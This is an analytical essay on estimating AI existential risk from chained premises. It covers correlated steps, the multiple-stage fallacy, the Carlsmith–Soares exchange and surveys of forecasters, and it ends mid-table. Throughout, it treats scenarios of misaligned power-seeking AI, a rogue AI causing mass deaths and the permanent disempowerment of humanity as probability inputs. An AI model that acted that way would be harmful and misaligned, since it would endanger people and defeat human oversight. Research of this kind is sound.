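Hard alignment makes both "misaligned" and "not corrected" more likely. Averaging the two columns gives "misaligned" a probability of 0.3 + 0.5q, from 0.40 to 0.60, and "not corrected" a probability of 0.1 + 0.8q, from 0.26 to 0.58. The product interval is 0.104 to 0.348.

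The right range comes from multiplying the two steps' probabilities within each column before averaging. Both steps occur with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 if alignment is hard and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 if it is easy. The probability of both is therefore 0.72q + 0.03(1 − q), which runs from 0.168 to 0.444. The product interval leaves out every case in which q is above about 0.46. Someone relying on it would think the probability could not exceed 35%, when the evidence allows 44%.

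The error comes from using the wrong range for the later step. Finding that a system is misaligned is evidence that alignment is hard. By Bayes' rule, a probability of 0.2 for "hard" rises to 0.16/0.40 = 0.4, and a probability of 0.6 rises to 0.48/0.60 = 0.8. The probability of "not corrected" given misalignment is then 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.42 at the low end and 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74 at the high end. Multiplying 0.40–0.60 by 0.42–0.74 gives the correct range, 0.168 to 0.444.

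People can easily get this wrong even when the question is worded as a conditional. Someone who hears "if the system is misaligned, how likely is it that nobody can correct it?" may imagine a misaligned system without updating their view of the shared driver, alignment difficulty. They would then answer 0.26 to 0.58.

### The size and sign of the error

For any exact value of q, the error from multiplying marginals is the covariance of the two steps, which is the probability that both occur minus the product of their marginals. Let a and b be the probabilities of the two steps. With a driver that has two states, the covariance is

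q(1 − q) × (a if hard − a if easy) × (b if hard − b if easy).

Averaging over the driver gives an average of two product distributions, so its gap from a true product follows the same formula as before. Here the gap is 0.4q(1 − q), which is 0.064 at q = 0.2 and 0.096 at q = 0.6. Adding these gaps to the ends of the product interval, 0.104 and 0.348, gives 0.168 and 0.444.

The covariance is zero if the state of the driver is known or if one of the steps does not respond to it. Otherwise it is positive if the two steps respond in the same direction and negative if they respond in opposite directions.

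Even a small covariance between steps can make the product of their marginal probabilities wrong by a large factor. Suppose each of three steps has probability 0.9 if alignment is hard and cannot happen if it is easy, and "hard" has probability 0.1. All three steps occur with probability 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 7%. Each step has a marginal probability of 0.09, so multiplying the three marginals gives about 0.07%, which is a hundred times too low. The proportional error is largest when an unlikely state of the world makes every step likely and the steps hardly ever happen without it.

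In the example, harder alignment makes "misaligned" more likely and "deployed" less likely, on the assumption that developers who see more failures hold back more systems. If the estimator has no idea whether alignment is hard, the range is 0.4 to 0.9 for "deployed" and 0.3 to 0.8 for "misaligned", and multiplying the endpoints gives a product interval of 0.12 to 0.72. But the probability that both steps occur is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 if alignment is hard and 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 if it is easy, so the right range is 0.27 to 0.32. The product interval is too wide because each end treats alignment as hard for one step and easy for the other.

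The next table compares the right range with the product of the marginal ranges for three states of knowledge about the driver.

| Probability that alignment is hard | Misaligned and not corrected: right range | Product of marginals | Deployed and misaligned: right range | Product of marginals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.275 | 0.295 | 0.358 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.168 to 0.444 | 0.104 to 0.348 | 0.28 to 0.30 | 0.24 to 0.48 |
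| 0 to 1 | 0.03 to 0.72 | 0.03 to 0.72 | 0.27 to 0.32 | 0.12 to 0.72 |

If an estimator knows nothing about the driver, alignment difficulty, the product of marginals is safe for both pairs, because the only link is between unknown probabilities. Once the estimator assigns it an exact probability, the events themselves are dependent, and the product is too low for the pair that moves together and too high for the pair that moves apart. So someone who researches alignment difficulty, narrows their range for it and keeps multiplying marginals can move from a safe interval to a wrong one.

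The covariance between the two steps' probabilities cannot be negative if shorter timelines never make either step less likely, even when timelines can take more than two values. If we draw two timelines independently from the same distribution, the shorter one gives both steps at least as high a probability as the longer one. The difference in one step's probability multiplied by the difference in the other's is therefore never negative, and the average of that product is twice the covariance. The argument fails if a step becomes more likely and then less likely as timelines shorten, and the sign can then depend on how probable each timeline is.

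Several drivers can also act on the same pair of steps. If the drivers are independent of each other and their effects on each step add, the covariances they create between the steps add too. A positive covariance from one driver may then cancel a negative one from another, and the product of the marginals may be close to the joint probability by coincidence.

### Which way the drivers push

The signs in the invented table are assumptions, and people who have thought hard about AI risk dispute some of them. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went through Carlsmith's argument, and Carlsmith answered many of the points. Soares is far more pessimistic than Carlsmith. He used a shorter chain of three premises and gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

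Short timelines seem to raise the probability of several steps at once. Most of the survival probability that Soares allows comes from the possibility that there is more time than he expects, and he would give humanity much better odds if advanced AI arrived after 2070. A short timeline makes it more likely that dangerous systems exist by the deadline, and it leaves less time for safety work, which makes misalignment more likely. Slow adoption would lower both probabilities, because it would keep some systems out of use until after the deadline and give researchers longer to work on the ones in use. Carlsmith expects ordinary delays from regulation, bureaucracy and fear of new technology, which he thinks have little to do with special caution about alignment.

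Carlsmith considers the ease of alignment "pretty uncorrelated, in a metaphysical sense" with timelines or with how well society responds. That seems right, since how hard a technical problem is does not depend on when people face it. But unrelated drivers can still each link steps in the chain. Whether developers build an aligned system depends on both the difficulty of the problem and the time they have, so "misaligned" is linked to "not corrected" through difficulty and to "arrives by the deadline" through timelines.

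The disagreement is sharper over whether visible failures would delay deployment. Carlsmith expects developers to learn from limited releases and to withdraw systems that cause trouble. He also imagines a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before anyone gets it under control, and he thinks this could lead to research bans and intense international coordination. He suggests Chernobyl and Three Mile Island as precedents for how societies react to much smaller disasters. On this view, if alignment is hard, misaligned systems are more common, but failures are also more frequent and frightening, which keeps some dangerous systems out of wide use.

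Soares doubts that society will act on such warnings. He calls the coronavirus pandemic a $10 trillion warning shot, and predicted that even after it, governments would not stop research on making viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling. Soares also thinks large business interests would favour pressing on with AI, and that people could always explain a failure by saying the system was not yet smart enough. If he is right, the difficulty of alignment barely lowers the probability of deployment.

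How this dispute is resolved changes the answer a good deal. In the invented example, visible failures cut the probability of deployment from 0.9 to 0.4 when alignment is hard, and the probability of "deployed and misaligned" is between 0.28 and 0.30. If the probability of deployment is 0.9 whether or not alignment is hard, the range becomes 0.36 to 0.54. The marginal range for "misaligned" and the estimator's view about alignment difficulty are the same in both cases.

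A fast takeoff, in which AI capabilities rise sharply over a short period, would weaken the warnings. Soares argues that few systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, because capabilities may jump past that range very quickly. Developers would then have less reason to delay deployment and less chance to correct a system afterwards, so both steps would become more likely. Carlsmith was sympathetic to this point and was considering revising his fifth premise, on permanent disempowerment, to reflect a stronger correlation with his fourth, on trillion-dollar damage.

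These arguments date from 2021 and rest mostly on intuition and analogy, so they are better evidence for the sign of the dependence between steps than for its size. Commenters on the exchange also disagreed about which driver matters most. One thought that disagreement about AI risk comes largely from different views on inner alignment, or whether a trained system adopts the goal it was trained towards. Another thought that optimism about global coordination and about choosing the right training goal mattered much more.

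### The multiple-stage fallacy

The main complaint against chained estimates is the multiple-stage fallacy, which Carlsmith acknowledged in his report. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, an article on the Alignment Forum, illustrates it with a forecast about Donald Trump. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which implies at most about a 2% chance overall. By late March, Trump had passed four of the six and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, whereas a 50% chance at each of the two remaining stages would have implied 25%.

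Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in the article, argues that anyone unwilling to give probabilities that look overconfident "can drive the apparent probability of anything down to zero" by adding stages. He recommends against the method altogether. Soares makes the same criticism of Carlsmith's estimate. An estimator who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each premise a probability near one half, so n premises yield about 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5% for six premises and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two.

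The effect also occurs with ranges. If an estimator never sets the upper end of a step's range above 0.8, the upper probability of a six-step chain cannot exceed 0.8⁶, or about 26%, whatever the evidence.

Soares argues that the later probabilities should be high because the stages share a driver. If the first few surprising stages all happen, some underlying force is probably behind them, and that force makes the later stages likely too. He adds that the early stages happening also makes the argument somewhat more credible, because whoever listed the stages probably had some insight.

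Carlsmith agreed with much of this but defended breaking an argument into premises. Some claims require many unlikely things to happen together, such as the prediction that you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thinks that when an underlying factor connects the stages, a good argument should make that factor a separate premise. In the Trump case, the premise might be "Trump is a really effective campaigner", and the estimate would separately account for the chance that he wins without being one.

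To apply that advice to an invented example, suppose that in August 2015 there was a 10% chance that Trump was an effective campaigner, who would pass each stage with probability 0.9, and that otherwise he would pass each with probability 0.4. Each stage then has a marginal probability of 0.45, and multiplying the six together gives 0.8%. The right answer is 0.1 × 0.9⁶ + 0.9 × 0.4⁶, or 5.7%. The conditional probabilities of the six stages rise from 0.45 to 0.50, 0.58, 0.68, 0.77 and 0.83, because each success is evidence that he is an effective campaigner. After four stages, he has a 64% chance of passing the other two. A low forecast at the start is therefore consistent with a high one in March. The article makes a similar point, allowing that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance in advance.

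The chain rule is sound, so the fallacy is a fault in the inputs and doesn't doom the method. But a particular estimate may still be far too low if the estimator doesn't revise their whole picture of the world as each premise comes true.

The figures Carlsmith and Soares gave for the six premises show how large the revision can be. Soares chose his off the cuff, to the nearest 5%, and they multiply to about 69%. He had predicted that the product would be lower than his 77% from three premises, because he expected to fall for the fallacy himself. Suppose an observer thinks that either Carlsmith or Soares has the right figures, with equal probability.

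| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Observer's trust in Soares's figures, given the earlier premises | Observer's probability for the premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advanced AI is feasible | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2. Strong incentives to build it | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| 3. Alignment is much harder than building flawed but attractive systems | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 4. High-damage power-seeking | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
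| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The last column multiplies to 37%, the average of the two men's totals, 5% and 69%. An observer who averages the two figures premise by premise, and so keeps equal trust in both men throughout, gets only 23%. The shared driver here is whose picture of the world is right, and the premises need no physical connection. Carlsmith's best candidate for a correlation between alignment difficulty and the other variables was a driver of this kind, the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about things in general.

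If the observer will not say how likely either man is to be right, the range for the chain is 5% to 69%. The product interval is the same because Soares's figure is higher than Carlsmith's for every premise, much as red paint raises the probability of red in both urns. The observer's main difficulty is the width of this range.

Soares also pointed out that the choice of which outcome to break into steps can bias the result. He sketched a chain in which survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions. The chain also has the weakness that Soares found in Carlsmith's chain for catastrophe. If the steps tend to occur together and the figures are marginal probabilities, their product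 is too low. In Soares's chain, the probability of survival could be as high as 50%, the probability of the least likely condition.

Part of the complaint is unrelated to dependence. A chain leaves out catastrophes in which some premise is false, such as one where developers deploy a dangerous system by accident even though nobody found it attractive. Soares adds some probability for these cases. Carlsmith accepts that they exist but doubts that they make up close to half of the total risk.

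### Two kinds of link in nuclear engineering

Engineers who assess nuclear plants have long dealt with both dependence and linkage, and they treat the two separately. The current US guidance is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009, revised 2017). A PRA, or probabilistic risk assessment, combines the probabilities of component failures and human errors into a frequency of accidents.

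Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause disables several components. Suppose each of two pumps fails once in 100 demands, and one in ten of those failures comes from something that stops both pumps, such as a shared maintenance error. If the pumps were independent, they would fail together once in 10,000 demands, but the shared cause raises this to at least once in 1,000. The dependence is between the failures themselves, so it remains even if every failure probability is known exactly. The NRC accepts more than one standard method for estimating common-cause failures, and tells analysts to consider them before dropping a component from the assessment as unimportant.

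NRC also guards against long products of human error probabilities. An operator who is ill or confused may make several mistakes in a row, so multiplying separate error rates can give an absurdly small number. Four errors with a probability of 1 in 100 each would multiply to 1 in 100 million. When analysts want to screen out an accident sequence, the guidance sets a floor of 1 in 100,000 for the joint probability of all its human errors. Analysts need a detailed analysis of the dependence between the errors to justify going below the floor. This helps guard against the multiple-stage fallacy, though the right level for such a floor depends on the field.

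The other kind of link is the state-of-knowledge correlation. It arises when analysts use the same data to estimate the probabilities of two or more events, so that an error in the data affects all the estimates. Suppose a plant has two valves of the same type, each of which fails with probability 0.001 if the design is sound and 0.1 if it is poor. Analysts put the chance of a poor design at 10%. The mean failure probability is 0.0109, and its square is about 0.00012. But the probability that both valves fail is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1², or about 0.0010, more than eight times as large. The valves fail independently under either design, so the difference comes entirely from uncertainty about the failure probability they share.

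The correlation matters to regulators because they compare the mean accident frequency with a limit. An estimator who reports only the full range for the two valves can ignore the correlation, because the probability that both fail is between 0.001² and 0.1² whether or not the valves share a design. Likewise, the product interval was right for "misaligned and not corrected" when the driver was wholly unknown.

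A 2008 report for nuclear plant operators by EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, quotes a regulatory guide that lets analysts skip formally calculating the correlation if they can show that it is unimportant. One way is to show that most of the risk comes from scenarios that don't include several events depending on the same parameter. Someone estimating AI risk could apply the same test by listing the unknowns behind each step's probability and looking for repeats. Carlsmith's chain would fail it, because alignment difficulty bears on at least his third, fourth and fifth premises.

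The NRC prefers probability distributions to ranges for uncertain inputs because, in its view, a range is not well suited to being carried through the calculation. Ranges can be carried through, as in the product interval and the bounds for unknown interaction, but they give no mean to compare with a limit. A distribution is also easier to justify for a valve than for alignment, because engineers can often use failure records from many plants, while the probability that alignment is hard, and its effect on each step, have to come from judgement. That is a reason to leave q as a range and to keep the same q in every step that depends on it.

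## Do estimates of AI risk steps move together?

People who estimate AI risk have little to go on except each other's opinions. If forecasters who think one step likely also tend to think the others likely, combining one person's estimate for the first step with another's for the second produces chains of estimates that none of them believes. Three groups have published step estimates in roughly Carlsmith's format.

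### A survey shuffled 5,000 times

For the 2022 essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a health economist writing as Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. The survey assumed that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), so it dropped Carlsmith's first premise. It kept his other five and added one, that nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task. Each answer was conditional on the earlier steps.

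Froolow then built 5,000 synthetic chains. For each chain, he picked a respondent at random separately for each of the six steps and multiplied their answers. He took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations.

Froolow's table of results gives an average answer to each question, apparently the geometric mean of the odds. (The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product, and the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen.) The six averages multiply to 18.7%, but the geometric mean of the 5,000 chains is 1.6%, and about half of the chains are below 3%. Froolow's explanation is that high and low answers don't cancel in a product. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% would not raise the product. He concluded that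 we probably live in a world where the risk of catastrophe is below 3%.

If we accept the simulation and treat each chain as an equally likely way the world might be, the probability of catastrophe is the simple mean of the chains' risks, not 1.6%. That mean is at least about 2.5%, because around 5% of the chains give a risk of 50% or more.

The other problem is that the method draws the estimate for each step independently. Froolow listed this among his main weaknesses, calling the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". In his example, AGI arrives through a detailed computer copy of a human brain, which might also make alignment easy. A simulation that draws this route to AGI should then draw its alignment estimate from a different pool.

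### What happens when each person's answers stay together

A commenter on the essay proposed a test. If answers to different questions are unrelated, multiplying Alice's first answer by Bob's second and Carol's third should give the same spread of results as multiplying Alice's own six answers. Froolow ran the comparison:

| | Answers shuffled between people | Each person's answers kept together |
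|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Simple mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |

He estimated that ignoring the correlation might lower the result by about 50%, and thought this tolerable when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude.

Only the second row of the table gives much information about linkage. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the average of a sum doesn't depend on how its terms are paired. If everyone answers every question, the geometric mean of the products is therefore the same however the answers are shuffled. The gap between 1.6% and 2.3% must come mostly from something else, such as the missing answers Froolow mentioned or the approximation he used to calculate the mean. The simple mean does depend on linkage. Shuffling makes the draws independent, so the simple mean of the chains is the product of the simple averages for the six questions, which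 is lower than the 18.7% from averages of odds. Keeping each person's answers together adds the effect of the covariances, which nearly doubles the result here.

This also weakens one of Froolow's defences, a check in which he merged two pairs of steps so that both answers in a pair came from the same person. The geometric mean hardly changed, but it could not have changed much whatever the correlation. Correlation can change the share of very low-risk chains, and that share fell in his check.

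His other defence was a table of correlations between the answers. He found more correlation than expected by chance, mostly positive and mostly involving the step on whether alignment is easy. He argued that his result would hold without one or two of the steps, but accepted that any critical flaw in the essay was likely to be here.

Small correlations can add up over six steps because there are 15 pairs of steps. Suppose the answers to each question average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and every pair of questions has a correlation of 0.2. Each pair then raises the average product by 0.2 × (0.3/0.6)², or 5%, so the 15 pairs raise it by about 75%, before counting effects that involve three or more questions. With 42 respondents, a correlation has to reach about 0.3 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, which Froolow used to highlight cells in his table. Multiplying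 the six averages could therefore give a result that is too low by nearly half, even if no cells were highlighted.

### Aida and Bjorn

Another commenter objected with an example of two imaginary forecasters. Aida gives each of six stages a probability of 10%, and Bjorn gives each 99%, so their overall estimates are one in a million and about 94%. The commenter said that someone who trusts them equally gets 47% by averaging the overall estimates, but 0.4% by using the geometric mean or splitting the problem into stages.

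The four methods in the table below use the same twelve answers:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Simple mean of the two overall estimates | 47% |
| Geometric mean of the two overall odds, turned back into a probability | 0.4% |
| Geometric mean of the two overall probabilities | 0.1% |
| Average the two answers at each stage (54.5%), then multiply | 2.6% |

The 0.4% comes from averaging the odds of two complete chains, with each person's answers kept together, not from splitting the problem into stages. Shuffling causes the drop from 47% to 2.6%.

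In a shuffled chain, a coin toss decides whether each of the six answers is Aida's or Bjorn's, so there are 64 equally likely chains. In 57 of them, at least two answers are Aida's and the product is below 1%. Only one chain, with all six answers from Bjorn, gives his 94%. Shuffling therefore gives his complete view a probability of 1 in 64, although one of the two forecasters holds it.

Froolow thought that 0.4% was the better summary, because a simple average is almost the same whether Aida's estimate is one in a million or 1%. But that is appropriate if the question is how likely the catastrophe is. Someone who thinks that either Aida or Bjorn is right, with equal probability, should say 47%, and raising Aida's estimate to 1% should barely change that. Froolow added that any single figure would mislead here and that people should look at the distribution. He compared it to buying a house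 that a bad electrician may have wired. The yearly risk of fire is 50% if he did and 1% if he didn't. The buyer should find out who did the wiring, because an average risk suits neither case.

The house example is a good argument for looking at the distribution, but not for shuffling. The same electrician affects the wiring in every room, and a simulation that drew each room's wiring from a different random house would miss that shared influence.

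### A model with a distribution for every step

In 2023 the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project published an interactive version of Carlsmith's chain in Analytica. Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, had asked a dozen reviewers for their own probabilities. For each premise, the modellers fitted a normal distribution to the log odds of the reviewers' answers. The program then drew a value for each premise and multiplied the values.

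The modellers state that they draw the premises independently and that the real covariances probably aren't zero. Each simulated product is therefore a composite, like one of Froolow's chains, although the write-up presents the results as the spread of expert opinion. In one chart, about 10% of "experts" put the risk above 17% and about 5% put it above 27%. Of the nine reviewers who gave a figure for all six premises, two have products of 30% or more. Independent draws would be expected to understate the upper tail in this way, but nine people are too few to settle whether they do here.

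The write-up also gives the reviewers' median as 9.15%, while in another chart, half of the simulated products are below 1%. Comparing the two numbers would exaggerate the effect of the modelling, because 9.15% does not seem to be the median of the reviewers' own products, which is 3.5% for the nine complete sets of answers. Multiplying the median answers for each premise gives 9.6%, so the published figure was probably calculated that way.

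The modellers explained the effect of added uncertainty more clearly than Froolow did. As they widened the spread around Carlsmith's figures, the median product fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly changed. If they had written the chain as a list of things that must all go right for humanity to survive, more spread would have made the median outcome look worse. They argued that both effects are misleading when estimating the probability of a catastrophe, which depends on the mean. The effect is real in the puzzle about aliens, because the probability that no other civilisation exists depends on the lower tail of the distribution.

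The argument relies on the covariances being zero. If the estimates for different premises rise together, widening the spread raises the mean.

### The reviewers' own chains

The table lists the nine complete sets of answers, in percent. The numbered columns are Carlsmith's premises: feasibility by 2070, incentives, alignment difficulty, high-damage failures, permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe. The last two rows give the lowest and highest answers in each column.

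| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Overall figure given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 43.5 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30.0 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11.4 | 12 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9.0 | 9 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
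| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Lowest answers | 25 | 20 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.000001 | |
| Highest answers | 90 | 90 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 54.3 | |

An observer who thinks one of these nine people is right, but will not say who is more likely to be, gets a range from 0.00002% to 43.5%. The product interval is wider, from 0.000001% to 54.3%. Its upper end is only a little too high, because Kokotajlo is at or near the maximum on almost every premise. Its lower end is about 18 times too low, because Thorstad gives the lowest answers only for premises 2, 3 and 5.

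The effect is easier to see without Thorstad. The lowest remaining answers for each step multiply to 0.02%, but the lowest product of any one remaining person's answers is Garfinkel's 0.4%. Nobody in the table except Thorstad holds a view near the lower end of that product interval.

Kokotajlo's overall figure, 65%, is well above the product of his answers and above the top of the product interval. In the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he said his real view is more pessimistic than his six stages imply, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy. A product interval built from conditional ranges is reliable only if the ranges contain the conditional probabilities people would give after properly supposing the earlier premises true. Participants in a workshop on the Analytica model said this was hard, because to judge premise 4 they had to imagine and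 weigh worlds with warning shots, worlds without them, and worlds where developers have already deployed well-aligned systems for defence.

Froolow's survey may also support this. In his table, the average direct estimate of the chance of an AGI catastrophe is 23.2%, while the product of the average estimates for the six steps is 18.7%. For self-described experts, the figures are 39.1% and 29.6%. Poor conditioning may not explain the whole gap, because averages of odds need not multiply to the average of people's own products, and the direct question may also have covered catastrophes outside the six steps.

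### The superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked 21 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, to estimate the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith reports the final medians from May 2023, after the forecasters had worked as a team and others had joined. The medians were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, and the median for the whole chain was 1%. Multiplying the six medians gives about 0.2%.

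The gap between 0.2% and 1% does not measure the size of the link between steps, because a product of medians can be higher or lower than a median of products. Twenty of the first 21 superforecasters gave six numerical answers when they worked alone, and the table compares them with Carlsmith's reviewers.

| | Nine reviewers | Twenty superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Range of people's own products | 0.00002% to 43.5% | 0 to 16% |
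| Product interval from the extreme answers | 0.000001% to 54.3% | 0 to 64% |
| Median of people's own products | 3.5% | 0.14% |
| Product of the median answers | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| Simple mean, each person's answers kept together | 11.2% | 1.5% |
| Simple mean, answers shuffled | 5.6% | 0.9% |

In both groups, as in Froolow's survey, the simple mean is 1.7 to 2 times as high when each person's answers are kept together. The reviewers' result doesn't depend on a single person, since without Kokotajlo their mean is still 7.1% with answers kept together and 4.0% otherwise. The superforecasters' result depends on one person, who gave 100% for both premise 3 and premise 4 and has a product of 16%. Without that person, both means are 0.7%, so there is no sign of a link between the answers.

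The upper end of the superforecasters' product interval, 64%, is also misleading because it is four times the highest product from any one forecaster's answers. The forecaster who gave 70% for disempowerment gave 30% for high-damage failures, and the one who was certain of high-damage failures gave 20% for disempowerment. The upper end combines one forecaster's high probability for disempowerment with another's certainty of high-damage failures.

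The two groups also differ in how strongly their answers on alignment difficulty and disempowerment correlate. Among the nine reviewers, the correlation between answers to premises 3 and 5 is 0.91, or 0.86 without Thorstad. Among the superforecasters it is 0.17. Most of the reviewers had spent years thinking about AI or philosophy, and may have had a general picture of how AI development will go that shaped both answers. The superforecasters seem to have judged the premises more separately, perhaps because they were less swayed by general optimism or pessimism, or because they conditioned less thoroughly.

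Twelve of the superforecasters gave an overall figure almost identical to the product of their answers, so their overall figures are not a separate check on the chain. Two others gave overall figures of 5% and 15%, the same as their answers for premise 5, although their answers multiply to 0.007% and 0.4%. These two may have read the premise 5 question as asking for the probability of everything up to that point, which would make their answer a marginal probability in a chain of conditional ones.

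Timelines are less closely linked to the other estimates than alignment difficulty is. Among the nine reviewers, the probability that powerful AI is feasible by 2070 has a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the product of the other five answers. Froolow found no significant difference in risk estimates between respondents who expected AGI before 2070 and those who didn't, though only ten people expected it in 2070 or later.

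### What agreement between forecasters can show

A correlation across people measures how their estimates for different steps vary together, not whether the events depend on each other. Suppose all forecasters agree that alignment is hard with probability 0.5, and agree on what follows in each case. Their answers are identical, so the correlation is undefined or zero, even though the steps may depend strongly on each other through alignment difficulty. Estimates can also be correlated when the events are unrelated, for example if optimistic people give low probabilities to both an AI catastrophe and an asteroid strike.

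Another commenter on Froolow's essay pointed out that the right treatment depends on where the correlation comes from. If it comes from errors of reasoning, such as a general pessimism that affects every answer, an analyst may want to remove it by shuffling the answers. But each person's answers should stay together if the correlation reflects real structure, such as a belief about alignment that bears on several steps. The analyst cannot determine which is the case from the numbers alone. Selection makes this harder, since people who find AI frightening are more likely to become experts on it, as Froolow noted about his own sample.

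Even so, people's complete chains are evidence of which combinations of probabilities someone has found coherent. The Analytica model and Froolow's simulation both gave weight to combinations that no respondent held and nobody had argued for. An analyst who wants to include them needs a reason, such as thinking that one reviewer understands the technical premises better and another understands the politics better.

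Correlations across people also miss the uncertainty within each person's view. In January 2026, the 10th and 90th percentiles of Kokotajlo's forecast for the arrival of artificial superintelligence were 2027 and 2195, and Lifland's were 2028 and 2165. Each might answer the later premises very differently if he knew that superintelligence would arrive in 2028 than if he knew it would arrive in 2150. When a questionnaire collects only one number per premise, each answer averages over those dates and hides how the answer depends on the date.

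A more direct method is to ask one person how a given discovery would change their estimate. In one experiment, researchers asked eight highly accurate forecasters how the answers to particular questions would affect their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Questions that the researchers developed through structured interviews with experts, and that would be settled by 2030, were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. Unlike a list of six probabilities, these answers show what a person thinks drives the risk.

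### Whether safety methods fail together

Some links concern the technology itself, so researchers can study them without surveying opinion. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines which alignment techniques share failure modes, or ways of going wrong. Developers who combine several techniques, a strategy called defence in depth, hope that one will catch what another misses. The paper points out that ten perfectly correlated techniques provide no more protection than one. If each technique fails with probability 0.1, ten independent techniques all fail together once in 10 billion cases, while ten perfectly correlated techniques do so once in ten.

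The paper describes this as perfect correlation between the techniques' failure probabilities, but the result requires the failures themselves to coincide. Suppose all ten techniques have the same unknown failure probability, either 0.01 or 0.5, and otherwise fail independently. Their failure probabilities are then perfectly correlated, yet even if that probability is 0.5, all ten fail together only about once in 1,000 cases. Layering helps a great deal here, but someone who multiplied ten average failure rates of 0.255 would get about one in a million and greatly overestimate the benefit.

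The paper suggests that a technique that fails fairly often may deserve more research than a more reliable one if its failures have different causes from those of the techniques already in use. It adds that if the failures of all the available techniques are highly correlated, an AI catastrophe is much more likely and developers should proceed more cautiously. Its analysis of which techniques share failure modes is theoretical, so it can help an estimator decide which steps to link, but the estimator must still judge how strong each link is.

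## Building and using a joint credal set

An estimator who has decided which unknown factor links the steps can include that factor in the calculation. The joint credal set then applies the same state of the factor to every step, which separate ranges cannot do.

### The procedure

1. Name the shared driver and list its possible states, such as "alignment is hard" and "alignment is easy". Exactly one of the states must hold.
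2. Choose a credal set Q over the states, using only what is known before any step has occurred.
3. For each state, give each step a range for its probability, given that state and all the earlier steps.
4. Within each state, multiply the lower ends of the ranges together, and then the upper ends.
5. Weight the lower products by the probabilities of their states and add them up. The smallest total that any distribution in Q allows is the lower probability of the catastrophe. The largest total, using the upper products, is the upper probability.

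In symbols, if state s has lower product L(s), upper product U(s) and probability q(s), the range runs

from min Σ q(s) L(s) to max Σ q(s) U(s), with q ranging over Q.

The sums come from the law of total probability, and the products from the chain rule within each state. The ranges in step 3 are conditional on the earlier steps, so the estimator doesn't have to assume that the steps are independent within a state. As with any product of conditional ranges, the result is exact if every combination of values is possible. Otherwise the bounds are still valid but may be too wide.

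Step 2 is easy to get wrong. In the example of hard and easy alignment, suppose an estimator gives "hard" a probability of 0.2, which would rise to about 0.73 if they learned that all three steps had occurred. If they picture the catastrophe while choosing Q, they may write down something close to 0.73. This counts the same evidence twice and raises the chain's probability from 0.08 to about 0.22.

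### The three-step example

In that example, the steps are "deployed", "misaligned" and "not corrected". Their probabilities are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 if alignment is hard, and 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 if it is easy. The products are 0.288 for hard and 0.027 for easy. If q is the probability that alignment is hard, the probability of the whole chain is 0.288q + 0.027(1 − q). With q between 0.2 and 0.6, the chain's probability ranges from 0.079 to 0.184.

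The table compares this range with two product intervals.

| Method | Deployed | Misaligned | Not corrected | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint credal set | | | | 0.079 to 0.184 |
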